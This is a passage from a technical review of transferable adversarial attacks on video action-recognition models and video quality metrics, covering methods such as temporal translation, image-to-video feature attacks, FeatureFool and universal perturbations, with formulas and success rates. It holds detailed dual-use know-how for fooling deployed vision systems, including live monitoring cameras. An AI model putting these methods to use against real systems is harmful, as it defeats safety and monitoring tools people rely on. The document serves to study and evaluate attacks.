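Spatial shifts didn't help against ordinary networks, although they did help against several defended ones. All of these methods are now old. The best attack in the comparison, which combines random transformations with random perturbations, fooled the other seven networks 96.5% of the time overall, and one of them, ViT, 90.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that the inventors of several newer methods had not compared them with older ones that did better, and they recommend that papers report how much computation an attack takes. Both points matter for video, where the published comparisons mostly use the older methods.

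### Do video models depend on the same frames?

Wei and colleagues suspected that video perturbations can also overfit to the frames that the source model relies on. If one model relies mostly on the start of a clip and another on the end, a perturbation computed on the first model may be concentrated in frames that the second model barely uses.

To test this, they ranked the frames of 400 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 clips by importance to each of six models: versions of a non-local network, SlowFast and TPN with 50-layer and 101-layer ResNet backbones. They measured importance in three ways. The first was to average a Grad-CAM map over each frame, where Grad-CAM uses gradients to map which regions a network's prediction depends on. The second was to black out one frame and record how much the loss rose. The third was to replace the frame with the average of its two neighbours and record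 the change in loss.

They then compared each pair of models with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dⱼ² / (T · (T² − 1))

T is the number of frames and dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of frame j. Identical rankings give ρ = 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With four frames, for example, the rankings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 differ by one place at every frame, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Wei and colleagues found low correlations between the models and concluded that different models rely on different temporal patterns.

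This evidence is weaker than it seems because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. Replacing one with the average of its neighbours may barely change the loss, and the ranking could then be mostly noise. Two noisy rankings correlate poorly even when the models work the same way. It would have helped to train the same network twice and compare the two copies' rankings, to show how much they disagree without any difference in design.

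Separate evidence indicates that perturbations depend on frame position. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used BIM with ε = 4 to attack video models, then randomly reordered the frames of the altered clips. Reordering removed much of the attack's effect but did far less harm to recognition of unaltered clips. A perturbation that stops working on its surrogate when the frames are reordered is unlikely to transfer well to a model that uses the frames differently.

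### Shifting the clip in time

The temporal translation attack of Wei and colleagues borrows the idea of spatial shifts and applies it to time. At each step, it makes copies of the clip shifted by every number of frames from −L to L. Frames that drop off one end reappear at the other. The attack computes the gradient for each copy, shifts that gradient back so that it lines up with the original frames, and adds the results together with weights ωᵢ:

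g = Σᵢ ωᵢ · shift₋ᵢ( ∇J( f(shiftᵢ(x + δ)), y ) )

The rest is the same as in FGSM or BIM.

A toy case shows what the averaging does. Take a clip of four frames and a surrogate that responds only to whatever is in the second slot, so that its gradient is always (0, 4, 0, 0). Let L = 1, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. When the clip moves one frame later, the original first frame lands in the second slot, and shifting the gradient back gives (4, 0, 0, 0). Without a shift the gradient stays at (0, 4, 0, 0), and when the clip moves one frame earlier it becomes (0, 0, 4, 0). The weighted sum is

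¼ · (4, 0, 0, 0) + ½ · (0, 4, 0, 0) + ¼ · (0, 0, 4, 0) = (1, 2, 1, 0)

The attack now disturbs three frames instead of one, so it has a better chance against a target that relies on the first or third slot.

Now suppose the surrogate responds to the content of the second frame, such as the moment a bat hits a ball, wherever it appears in the clip. The gradient then moves with the frame, so shifting it back always gives (0, 4, 0, 0), and the average equals the original gradient. Temporal translation therefore spreads out the part of the gradient that depends on the slot and keeps the part that depends on the content, which other models are more likely to share.

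In the main experiments L was 7, so each step used 15 copies of the clip. The weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of L/3, which gives the unshifted copy about 17% of the total weight and each copy shifted by seven frames 0.2%. Ten steps take 150 gradient calculations, compared with ten for BIM.

### How often the shifted attack transfers

Wei and colleagues used the three 101-layer models as surrogates and attacked the other models with ε = 16, in either one step or ten steps of 1.6. The input was 32 frames, every other frame from 64 consecutive ones. They again used one clip per class, 400 for Kinetics-400 and 101 for UCF-101.

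On average, temporal translation fooled the targets on 61.56% of the Kinetics-400 clips and 48.60% of the UCF-101 clips. These averages seem to be for the one-step version, since Wei and colleagues write that ten steps with momentum and translation, at 63.50%, beat the one-step result on Kinetics-400. They also added translation to three existing attacks:

| Attack | UCF-101, alone | UCF-101, with translation | Kinetics-400, alone | Kinetics-400, with translation |
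|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial shifts, one step | 45.96% | 52.48% | 54.38% | 63.22% |
| Momentum, ten steps | 33.58% | 44.80% | 40.60% | 63.50% |
| Attention-guided attack, ten steps | 9.98% | 12.87% | 8.52% | 10.58% |

Translation helped in every case, and its gain of 23 percentage points for momentum on Kinetics-400 is too large to be chance. The attention-guided attack is designed to change which parts of the input the surrogate attends to. Wei and colleagues attribute its failure to video models having different attention maps, which means that disrupting one model's map has little effect on another's.

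The averages probably overstate how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar model. The targets for each surrogate include a 50-layer version of the same network, and when the surrogate was the non-local network, the attack fooled that version at a high rate at every value of L. For the other targets, success rose with L at first and then levelled off. The comparison with momentum alone is also uneven, because translation uses 15 times as many gradients per step. Averaging over many slightly altered inputs usually helps on photographs too, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to time.

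A test of other kinds of shift gives some idea of how much the timing matters. With the non-local network as surrogate, Wei and colleagues compared small shifts with random ones and with "remote" ones that move the clip by about half its length:

| Shifts | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent frames | 65.56% | 43.37% |
| Random | 58.06% | 23.25% |
| Remote | 57.31% | 26.81% |

Large shifts did much worse than small ones, especially over ten steps, although they should work at least as well if the only aim were to make the perturbation independent of frame position. Wei and colleagues explain that small shifts give a more stable gradient. A clip shifted by half its length and joined end to start contains a sudden jump, and its gradient may not be much use for the original clip.

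The choice of weights made little difference. With a one-step attack, the success rate was 65.1% with equal weights, 66.4% with linearly decreasing weights and 66.8% with bell-curve weights. With ten steps, the rates were 49.8%, 52.6% and 51.4%. All three ten-step rates are higher than the 43.4% for adjacent shifts in the other test, even though adjacent shifts are the standard method. The two tests must have differed in some way, and differences of a few points between variants are weak evidence that one is better.

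### Why one step can beat ten

In these experiments, one-step attacks often transferred better than ten-step attacks. Wei and colleagues found this surprising because iterated attacks on images, such as those with momentum or random resizing, transfer better than one-step attacks. They concluded that iterated attacks tend to overfit in video, which has many more values to adjust than images do.

The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that video is less unusual than this implies. Plain BIM also transferred worse than FGSM on photographs, by 20% to 29%. The problem was easier to fix on photographs, where adding momentum was enough to overtake FGSM. On video, momentum had to be combined with temporal translation, and even then it overtook the one-step version of translation only on Kinetics-400. On UCF-101 it remained behind, at 44.8% to 48.6%.

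Part of FGSM's advantage may come from the size of its changes. It moves every value with a nonzero slope by the full 16. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16 only if the slope never changes sign, and a single step in the opposite direction reduces the total change to 12.8. One-step perturbations are therefore larger on average under the same ε, and probably easier to see. Comparing the attacks at the same average change would show how much of the difference is due to overfitting.

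### Little gain from the Temporal Pyramid Network

With the non-local network and SlowFast as surrogates, ten steps of temporal translation raised the success rate by more than 30% compared with BIM for every target. With TPN as the surrogate, temporal translation gained little. In one step, it improved on FGSM by less than 1% against the 101-layer SlowFast. Spatial shifts did better than temporal ones here.

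Wei and colleagues suggest that TPN is less sensitive to temporal patterns, which fits its use of several tempos at once. If the surrogate's gradient is already spread evenly across the frames, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shifting and averaging leaves it unchanged. But they did not measure how evenly TPN's gradient is spread, so this explanation remains a guess.

TPN also held up fairly well in a newer test that attacked the target models directly. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) covers targeted attacks on 19 video models, using 100 videos from Kinetics-400 and ε = 8 for the white-box attacks. The average success rate against TPN was 59.6%, the fourth lowest. Rates ranged from 49.5% for TAdaFormer, which adapts its processing to each moment in the clip, to 76.9%. Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that how a model combines evidence over time matters more than whether it is a convolutional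 network or a transformer.

That is plausible but hard to establish from this comparison. TSN, an older model that simply averages its predictions for separate parts of the clip, did slightly better than TPN, at 58.4%. The benchmark's results also show only how hard each model is to fool, not how good a surrogate it is.

### Making neighbouring frames agree

In *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025), Li, Ni and Pang argue that earlier attacks, including temporal translation, work only if the surrogate and target models have similar boundaries between classes. Their method adds the background of a different action, which should mislead almost any model. For example, surfing clips usually show the sea and riding clips often show a road, so adding a faint road to a surfing clip may push a model toward the wrong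 label.

The attack first removes the people and objects from one random video per class, leaving one background for each class. It then fine-tunes the surrogate to recognise these backgrounds. A reinforcement learning agent picks a background for each frame, and the attack blends it in at 20% strength. Blending could change a pixel value by as much as 51, so the later steps clip the result to the budget. They also push the video toward the background's class and favour perturbations whose gradients point in similar directions for neighbouring frames.

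Li and colleagues report that the method substantially improves transfer on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. But part of the agent's reward depends on how well each background fools a set of other models, which the paper calls black-box target models. If the final target is one of them, the attacker needs its probabilities, so the attack is no longer a pure transfer attack. An attacker could use stand-ins instead, but would then need several video models rather than one.

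### One pattern for every frame

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes the perturbation as consistent as possible between frames by adding the same pattern to all of them. The attack works without optimisation or queries to the target.

The attack starts with a second video, the "attack video", which can be about anything. The program estimates how far each pixel moves between frames and picks the frame with the most motion. It then runs the attack video through an ordinary C3D or I3D network and traces the score for the video's class back to the pixels of the chosen frame, discarding negative contributions. This technique, guided backpropagation, produces a sharp outline of whatever raised the score. The program multiplies the outline by a strength α, normally 0.4, and adds it to every frame of the clip. The outline has only positive values, so adding it can only make pixels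 brighter.

The choice of frame matters more than the choice of attack video. Choosing the frame at random lowered the success rate for C3D on UCF-101 from 70% to 53%, although the pattern changed the clip by about the same amount. A randomly chosen attack video worked as well as the one most similar to the target clip.

The headline success rates of 70% to 74%, measured on 100 clips from each of three datasets, match those for cases where the network that supplied the outline had the same design and training data as the target. This is unusually favourable for an attacker. When the designs differed, with C3D supplying the outline for an attack on I3D or the reverse, the rates were 64% to 68%. When the design was the same but the training data differed, they were 64% to 70%. Tang and colleagues did not report a test in which both differed, which is the situation an attacker would usually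 face.

The small drop between models makes sense, because an attack that never optimises against the surrogate has little opportunity to overfit to it. However, it succeeds less often under ideal conditions, where BIM would normally come close to 100%. Because the pattern repeats, the order of the frames hardly matters. The attack still succeeded on 62% to 66% of the clips after Tang and colleagues reordered the frames.

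Tang and colleagues describe the changes as barely perceptible. At the normal strength, their image-quality figures correspond to a typical change of 8 to 10 levels out of 255. The change concentrates along outlines, however, so individual pixels may change by much more. The success rate depends heavily on α, rising from between 19% and 30% at 0.1 to at least 95% at 1.0. At 1.0, the typical change on UCF-101 was about 42 levels for C3D. The limit on each pixel in those trials must therefore have been well above the 16 that Wei and colleagues used, so the success rates of the two attacks aren't comparable.

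All four attacks in Tang and colleagues' comparison were query attacks, so it doesn't show whether FeatureFool transfers better than temporal translation. FeatureFool did about as well as the bullet-screen comments, with a higher success rate in three of six cases and a lower one in the other three, without the 3,000 to 5,100 queries that the comments needed on average. The target models were not very strong, and I3D's accuracy was only 62% on UCF-101 and 48% on HMDB-51.

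### Transformers and unfamiliar training data

The main transfer results for temporal translation and FeatureFool are on convolutional video networks. There is less evidence about transfer to or between video transformers, and some of the most useful evidence comes from tests on photographs. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, momentum attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, four times as often as they fooled ViT, a transformer.

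It is less clear how well attacks transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports a notable drop in success when attacks on image transformers move to convolutional targets. Its method strengthens the coarser patterns in the perturbation, which different designs are more likely to share, and suppresses gradients peculiar to the surrogate. But Wang and colleagues found no such drop for one attack designed for transformers, which evens out extreme gradients inside the network. Computed on ViT, it fooled VGG-16 on 80% of the photographs and PiT, another transformer, on 61%. VGG-16 may just be easy to fool, so comparing these two targets can't show how much of the difference comes from their designs.

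Video transformers are not especially hard to attack directly. In tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, attacks succeeded on average 66% of the time against TimeSformer and 62% against Video Swin, which is within the range for convolutional models. Resistance to direct attacks is therefore not a reason to expect transfer attacks on them to fail, but these results don't show how often a perturbation computed on one of the two models would fool the other.

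The other common shortcut is to assume that the attacker's training data closely resembles the target's. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) criticised black-box attacks on video for this assumption. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) made much the same criticism of transfer attacks, whose surrogates often learn from the target's own dataset with the same list of labels. FeatureFool lost only about four percentage points on average when the training data differed, but its three datasets all consist of short clips of human actions, so this is little evidence of how well it would work against targets trained on other kinds of video.

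## Using image models to attack video models

Networks trained on photographs are plentiful and take little compute to run, but an attacker who has only these networks has no usable action labels. Attacks computed on them avoid the need for labels by disturbing intermediate features, the values a network computes in its middle layers.

### A starting point for queries

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) used image networks to reduce the number of queries a black-box attack needs. Their attack, V-BAD, runs each frame through networks trained on ImageNet and computes which pixel changes would push the intermediate features toward random noise or, in a targeted attack, toward the features of a video from the chosen class. It keeps only the sign of each change, which gives a pattern of pluses and minuses for each frame.

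The attack then cuts the pattern into 64 patches per frame and uses queries to find a weight for each patch. It tries random sets of weights along with their opposites, and shifts toward those that worked better. Each update takes 48 queries. For a 32-frame clip, the attack estimates 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights instead of millions of pixel values.

Jiang and colleagues compared starting patterns on clips from 20 classes of UCF-101, with a limit of 300,000 queries. The query counts leave out failed attacks.

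| Starting pattern | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 107,499 | 95% |
| The same sign everywhere | 51,786 | 70% |
| From one image network | 57,361 | 100% |
| From three image networks | 49,797 | 100% |

The image networks more than halved the number of queries compared with random signs. Using the same sign everywhere appears to need equally few queries, but only because its average omits the 30% of clips on which it failed.

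Untargeted attacks needed far fewer queries. On UCF-101, V-BAD took an average of 3,642 queries against I3D and 784 against a model that combines an image network with an LSTM. A version that used the same sign everywhere and random groups of pixels took 5,143 against I3D and 8,674 against the LSTM model. The reduction in queries was much larger for the LSTM model, which passes frames through a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The attacker's networks were also trained on ImageNet.

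Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the image networks' pattern matched the video model's true gradient. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| · |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For the image networks' pattern, the average was −0.0003, so the pattern was almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient and pointed slightly the wrong way. After the queries corrected the pattern, the average was still only 0.005.

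In V-BAD, a patch that points the wrong way does little harm because the attack can give it a negative weight. The image networks probably helped by supplying a useful pattern of positive and negative signs within each patch. But without queries to correct it, a small step along this pattern would not have helped the attacker.

### Turning the features away

The Image To Video attack (I2V) of Wei and colleagues needs no queries. It takes many steps on the image network, each computed from the altered frame, so the gradient at the starting point says little about where it ends up. For each frame xᵢ, it looks for

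the δᵢ that minimises cos(φ(xᵢ + δᵢ), φ(xᵢ)), subject to the budget ε,

where φ(x) is the list of features that one chosen layer of the image network computes. Once it has altered every frame, it puts them back in their original order. The features of the clean frame take the place of a label, since the attack only has to move away from them.

A case with two features shows why this should change a prediction. Suppose the clean frame has the features (3, 4), and the network computes the score of the correct class by multiplying the features by the weights (0.6, 0.8) and adding the results. The score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Now suppose the attack changes the features to (4, −3). Their length is still 5, but the cosine with the clean features has fallen from 1 to

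(3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0

and the class score has fallen to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. Any class with a positive score now wins.

The example works neatly because the class weights point in exactly the same direction as the clean features, whereas in a trained network they match only roughly. I2V also attacks a middle layer, so the change has to pass through the rest of the network before it affects any score.

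The layers that Wei and colleagues used end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The features from these layers are never negative, so the cosine between two lists of them can't be below 0. To reach 0, the attack has to switch off every feature that was active in the clean frame and activate others.

When the frame is unaltered, the cosine is at its maximum of 1, where its gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. I2V therefore starts by adding a hundredth of one brightness level to every value. It then takes 60 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each step, and limits the total change to ε = 16. I2V has to repeat this process for every clip, unlike attacks that use universal perturbations or trained generators.

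### Do image and video networks share features?

Wei and colleagues expected the attack to transfer because image and video networks compute similar features. They averaged the features of 400 Kinetics-400 clips in four image networks and three video networks and compared them using cosine similarity. In the second to fourth blocks of the video networks, the similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.38 for clean clips and were nearly the same for adversarial clips.

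These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If none of the features are negative, their cosine similarity can't be negative, and even two unrelated feature vectors will usually score well above zero. Wei and colleagues also picked the image layers that gave the highest similarity. A comparison with an untrained network would have shown how much of the similarity comes from learning.

The measure doesn't predict an attack's success very well either. The features of the image network ResNet-101 were less similar to TPN's than to SlowFast's in all three blocks, yet attacks computed on ResNet-101 fooled TPN more often than SlowFast on both datasets.

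A second test tracked the cosine similarity between clean and altered features over the 60 steps, in the image network and in a video network. The two similarities fell together, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 for SlowFast and TPN. This shows that the attack moves the video network's features, but the correlation doesn't measure how far. If the image network's similarity fell from 1 to 0.5 to 0 while the video network's fell from 1 to 0.95 to 0.9, the correlation would still be 1.

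The success rates are better evidence that image and video networks have something in common, since nothing else would explain why an attack computed entirely on photographs works on a video model.

### Success with different image networks

Wei and colleagues tried four layers in each image network and found the middle ones worked best. A likely reason is that early layers detect simple edges and colours, which later layers can still use even when they are disturbed, while the last layers are specialised for the ImageNet labels. For ResNet-101, they chose the second of its four blocks.

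The six targets were the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of the non-local network, SlowFast and TPN. For comparison, Wei and colleagues adapted dispersion reduction, an earlier attack that makes an image's features more uniform and also needs no labels. The table gives average success rates over the six targets.

| Image network | I2V, UCF-101 | Dispersion reduction, UCF-101 | I2V, Kinetics-400 | Dispersion reduction, Kinetics-400 |
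|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.7% | 20.8% | 58.2% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 20.3% | 75.0% | 41.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6% | 14.2% | 54.3% | 28.2% |
| VGG-16 | 35.8% | 17.3% | 55.3% | 27.5% |

I2V did far better with every network. Dispersion reduction was allowed disturbances of the same size and did much worse, so size alone probably doesn't explain I2V's success, though no test used plain random noise of the same strength.

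ResNet-101 was the best surrogate by about 17 percentage points on Kinetics-400 and 19 on UCF-101. Wei and colleagues attribute this advantage to its similarity to the six targets, which all use a 3D ResNet backbone. An attacker who didn't know the target's design might get results closer to those of the other three surrogates, which still fooled the targets on more than half of the Kinetics-400 clips.

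The attack can also use several image networks at once by minimising the sum of their cosines. With all four, the average success rate was 77.88% on Kinetics-400 and 65.68% on UCF-101. The paper's headline figures are these averages, which are only three to four points higher than those for ResNet-101 alone. On Kinetics-400, the extra networks raised success against the 101-layer non-local network from 56% to 65% but slightly lowered it against both versions of TPN. The ensemble may be more useful against targets that aren't based on ResNet, but this experiment didn't include any.

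The Kinetics-400 figures are probably a little optimistic, because Wei and colleagues chose the layers, step size and number of steps by checking which worked best against video models trained on Kinetics-400. An attacker who can't query the target can't do this.

### Where video surrogates still won

Wei and colleagues also ran existing transfer attacks on the 101-layer video models and counted only targets whose design differed from the surrogate's. The table shows three of these attacks on Kinetics-400. TAP, which comes from image research, pushes intermediate features away from their clean values, as I2V does. The last column averages the image ensemble's published rates for the same four targets.

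| Video surrogate | FGSM | Temporal translation | TAP | Image ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local network | 41.3% | 44.6% | 43.8% | 82.5% |
| SlowFast | 46.9% | 40.6% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| TPN | 58.9% | 20.3% | 62.6% | 73.4% |

The image ensemble did best in every comparison. The table also supports the suspicion that temporal translation originally averaged around 60% on Kinetics-400 in large part because some targets were smaller versions of the surrogate. Without those targets, it succeeded on 20% to 45% of the clips.

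The video surrogates did much better after a fine-tuning step, which takes a finished adversarial clip and pushes its intermediate features further in the direction they have already moved. With this step, attacks computed on TPN beat the image ensemble on Kinetics-400. In a later repetition of the experiment, two such attacks reached 81.1% and 82.6%. The image ensemble still did better on UCF-101, and it also beat attacks computed on the other two surrogates.

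Wei and colleagues suggest that Kinetics-400 contains more motion than UCF-101 and that TPN captures it best, so that attacking TPN can disrupt motion in a way that attacking image networks can't. This explanation doesn't fit well with the TimeSformer results, in which removing attention across frames barely lowered accuracy on Kinetics-400. TPN may be a good surrogate simply because it was the most accurate of the three models.

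The comparison also mixes two differences. I2V uses image networks, but it also attacks features over 60 steps, while most competing attacks raise the loss on the correct label. The large effect of fine-tuning, which works on features, suggests that the choice of what to attack matters a lot. Wei and colleagues don't report running I2V's cosine loss on a video network, which would separate the two effects. Their results show that an attacker can do well without a video model, but not that image networks are better surrogates.

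### Reweighting the ensemble and mixing the frames

The original ensemble uses one layer from each network and weights every network's cosine equally. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in one network counts as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 in another, even if one of them matters more for transfer. In *Adaptive Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks From Images to Videos* (2024), Wei and colleagues instead attack several layers of each network and adjust each layer's weight according to its cosine at the previous step. They also extend the targets from convolutional networks to video transformers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues have since applied the image-to-video approach to video-language models in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*.

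I2V treats the frames as separate images, so shuffling them before the attack would make no difference. In *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wang, Guo and Wang added two terms that link the frames.

The "global" term blends frames. The attack picks two frames at random, averages them, and applies I2V's cosine loss to the blend:

minimise cos( φ((x₁ + x₂)/2 + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2), φ((x₁ + x₂)/2) )

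Blending halves the strength of each perturbation and mixes it with another frame's content. A perturbation that works only with the exact details of its own frame will therefore do badly, which may be why blending improves transfer. The method uses three such combinations. Using more brought no clear improvement, and blending three frames instead of two worked slightly worse.

The "local" term is meant to disrupt motion by making the features of neighbouring frames less similar than they normally are. It adds the average cosine similarity between the features of neighbouring altered frames to the loss, with a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 0.1, the term no longer helped, probably because it interfered with the main loss.

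An image network can only replace a video network here if both give high similarity to the same neighbouring frames. Wang and colleagues compared four image networks with TPN across 400 clips and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.997 in frame similarity. But almost any network would give a higher similarity for a nearly motionless clip than for a fast one, so we would expect a high correlation even if the networks had little else in common.

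The table shows average success rates against the same six targets. Wang and colleagues got the plain I2V figures by running the published code themselves.

| Image network | UCF-101, I2V | UCF-101, both terms added | Kinetics-400, I2V | Kinetics-400, both terms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39.4% | 45.9% | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.2% | 68.8% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 36.3% | 44.6% | 55.4% | 62.3% |
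| VGG-16 | 36.6% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 69.5% |
| All four | 68.2% | 72.6% | 78.8% | 82.3% |

The new terms helped in every row. The 13-point gain for VGG-16 on Kinetics-400 is much too large to be chance, but the ensemble gained only three to five points. On UCF-101, Wang and colleagues' run of the plain ensemble scored 2.5 points higher than the original paper reported, so just repeating the experiment can produce differences of that size.

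Most of the improvement on Kinetics-400 came from blending, which ignores the order of the frames. Used alone, it added between 1.5 and 9.6 points. The local term, the only part that depends on which frames are neighbours, changed the rate by between −0.6 and +2.4 points. It did more on UCF-101, where it added 6.1 points for ResNet-101. This again fits the idea that models trained on Kinetics-400 make little use of motion.

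Choosing a better image network had a larger effect than either term. Wang and colleagues also tried DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Their comparison with TPN as a surrogate used Kinetics-400 and appears to cover the four non-local and SlowFast targets:

| Attack | Surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, fine-tuned | TPN | 81.1% |
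| TAP, fine-tuned | TPN | 82.6% |
| I2V | DenseNet-121 | 81.7% |
| I2V with both terms | DenseNet-121 | 84.0% |
| I2V with both terms | DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 | 85.5% |

Plain I2V on this one network nearly matched the best attack on a video surrogate. It also did better than the four-network ensemble with both terms, whose published rates for the same four targets average 79.3%. The one result in which a video surrogate clearly did better therefore depended partly on Wei and colleagues' choice of image networks. But an attacker can't know in advance which network will transfer best, and comparing several on the targets gives image surrogates more chances to produce the highest rate.

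### From labels to quality scores

Streaming services use video quality metrics to judge automatically how good a video looks. Many of these metrics are neural networks, and someone might want to raise the score they give a poor video. Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics*, adapted I2V for this purpose. They expected transfer to be harder than in classification, because quality metrics depend on fine texture and noise, which different metrics treat differently.

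Their attack, IC2VQA, applies the cosine loss to networks that score the quality of photographs. It also applies the loss to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and adds a term that keeps the perturbations of neighbouring frames similar so that the video doesn't flicker. Wang and colleagues used nearly the opposite term to make neighbouring frames differ.

To measure the attack's success, Gotin and colleagues gradually strengthened the perturbation so that the video's real quality fell roughly linearly. A reliable metric's scores should fall with it, giving a correlation near 1, and a successful attack should bring that correlation closer to 0. With SPAQ as the image metric, the rank correlation fell to between 0.30 and 0.37 for three video metrics. A query attack designed for quality metrics lowered it to between 0.29 and 0.39 and did better on only one of the three.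 The test used about ten videos, so the ranking of the two attacks is uncertain.

I2V's loss contributed little to this result. In a separate test on one video metric, Gotin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 with the cosine loss on the image metric alone. Adding CLIP lowered it to 0.43, and the term for neighbouring frames lowered it to 0.35. The measure is flawed because it ignores the sign of the correlation. An attack that made the score rise steadily as the video got worse would be ideal for the attacker, but its correlation of −1 would count as a complete failure, just as +1 would.

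A follow-up paper, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Maximization and Targeting* (Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), measured the change in the score directly. Without any term that pushed the score upward, the attack changed the scores of the video metrics TiVQA and VSFA by −2.5% and +0.5%. When the attack also maximised the image metric's score, the changes were +10% and +11%. This makes sense because an attack can fool a classifier by moving its features far enough in any direction, but it has to move a quality score in one particular direction.

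Even these gains depended on the choice of surrogate. Seven of the eight image metrics raised TiVQA's score by at most 1.3%, and only SPAQ reached 10%. For each pair of metrics, Gotin and colleagues report the best result from 18 combinations of budget and number of steps. The best settings differed between pairs in ways they couldn't predict, so an attacker would have to query the target to find them.

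The follow-up added two metrics, DOVER and VMAF, which gave very different results. No single surrogate raised DOVER's score by more than 1.4%. VMAF, which compares a video with its original, rose by 26% to 28%, but it also rose by 25.7% under a simple iterated attack and under a query attack that uses random squares. Almost any perturbation seems to raise VMAF's score in this test, so the large gain is weak evidence that anything transferred from the image metrics.

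## Perturbations made once: universal patterns and trained generators

Temporal translation and I2V both compute a new perturbation for every clip. Temporal translation takes 150 gradient calculations on a video network, each covering the whole clip. I2V takes 1,920 on an image network, 60 for each of 32 frames, which amounts to 60 passes through the clip. This much computation is practical for a few videos but not for live footage. At 30 frames a second, I2V would need 1,800 gradient calculations for every second of video.

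Two kinds of attack do their optimisation in advance. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern meant to work on any video, so applying it takes only one addition per pixel value. A perturbation generator is a neural network that outputs a new perturbation for each frame or clip in a single pass. Neither can fit a clip as closely as an attack that optimises on that clip, so both are likely to succeed less often.

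### Patterns for live video

In *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2019), Li, Neupane and colleagues attacked systems that label a live stream, such as cameras that watch for falls in a home for the elderly. Their attacker can intercept the stream and add a pattern to it, but doesn't know what will happen next. They argue that replaying old footage would be riskier because the wrong people or weather could give the attack away.

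Their method resembles a GAN (generative adversarial network). In an ordinary GAN, a generator turns random numbers into fake images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Li and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an already trained C3D classifier whose weights stay fixed. The generator outputs a 16-frame pattern, and training adjusts the generator's weights so that C3D makes the desired mistakes when the pattern is added to training clips. The attack is white-box because it uses the target model's gradients.

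Besides causing errors, the pattern should affect only one kind of activity, such as falling, because a system that mislabels everything would soon attract attention. It also has to work wherever the classifier's clip begins. If the attacker repeats the pattern (p₁, p₂, …, p₁₆) over a stream and the classifier's clip starts one frame late, the clip receives (p₂, …, p₁₆, p₁). A pattern made for one alignment fits only one of the 16 possible starting points, and Li and colleagues found that such patterns did not achieve high success rates. They added a step between the generator and the classifier so that training favours patterns that work from every starting point.

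The resulting pattern made C3D misclassify more than 80% of the targeted activities, while accuracy on other activities stayed relatively high. This held on UCF-101 and on Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures. Some Jester gestures, such as sliding a hand left and sliding it right, can't be told apart from a single frame, so white-box attacks, at least, can work even on datasets where appearance isn't enough to identify the action. Li and colleagues also tried one still pattern on every frame, which worked extremely well in many cases but failed on some videos.

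Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, published in 2022, turned the universal pattern into a transfer attack. They don't train a network to draw it. They use procedural noise, which computer graphics programs use to draw textures such as clouds. One of their two versions starts from Perlin noise p, a smooth random function of position and time, and adds up copies at finer and finer scales:

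pattern(x, y, t) = sin( 2πc · Σₗ p(2ˡx/w₁, 2ˡy/w₂, 2ˡt/w₃) )

The wavelengths w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how quickly the pattern changes across the picture, down the picture and over time. The number c sets how many light and dark bands the pattern has. The number of scales is the fifth setting to choose.

The attacker picks these settings on a surrogate video model by particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidate settings at once, each drawn toward the best values found so far. The aim is to push the surrogate's intermediate features as far as possible from their clean values, however the pattern is aligned with the clip. Generating the noise takes about 0.015 seconds per frame, or 67 frames a second, which is faster than most video plays.

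Xie and colleagues report higher success rates and smaller changes than earlier universal patterns, including Li and colleagues' pattern, although that one was designed for a known target. With only five settings, the search has little room to overfit to the surrogate, which may be one reason the pattern transfers.

### Breaking temporal consistency

Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, made a universal video perturbation without using any video. Their attacker has 10,000 ImageNet photographs and one image network. The pattern has 32 frames, δ₁ to δ₃₂, and training adjusts one of them at a time. For each photograph x, the program adjusts the current pattern frame δₙ to lower the sum of two losses:

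adversarial loss = Σₖ cos( φ(x + ηₖ), φ(x + δₙ) )

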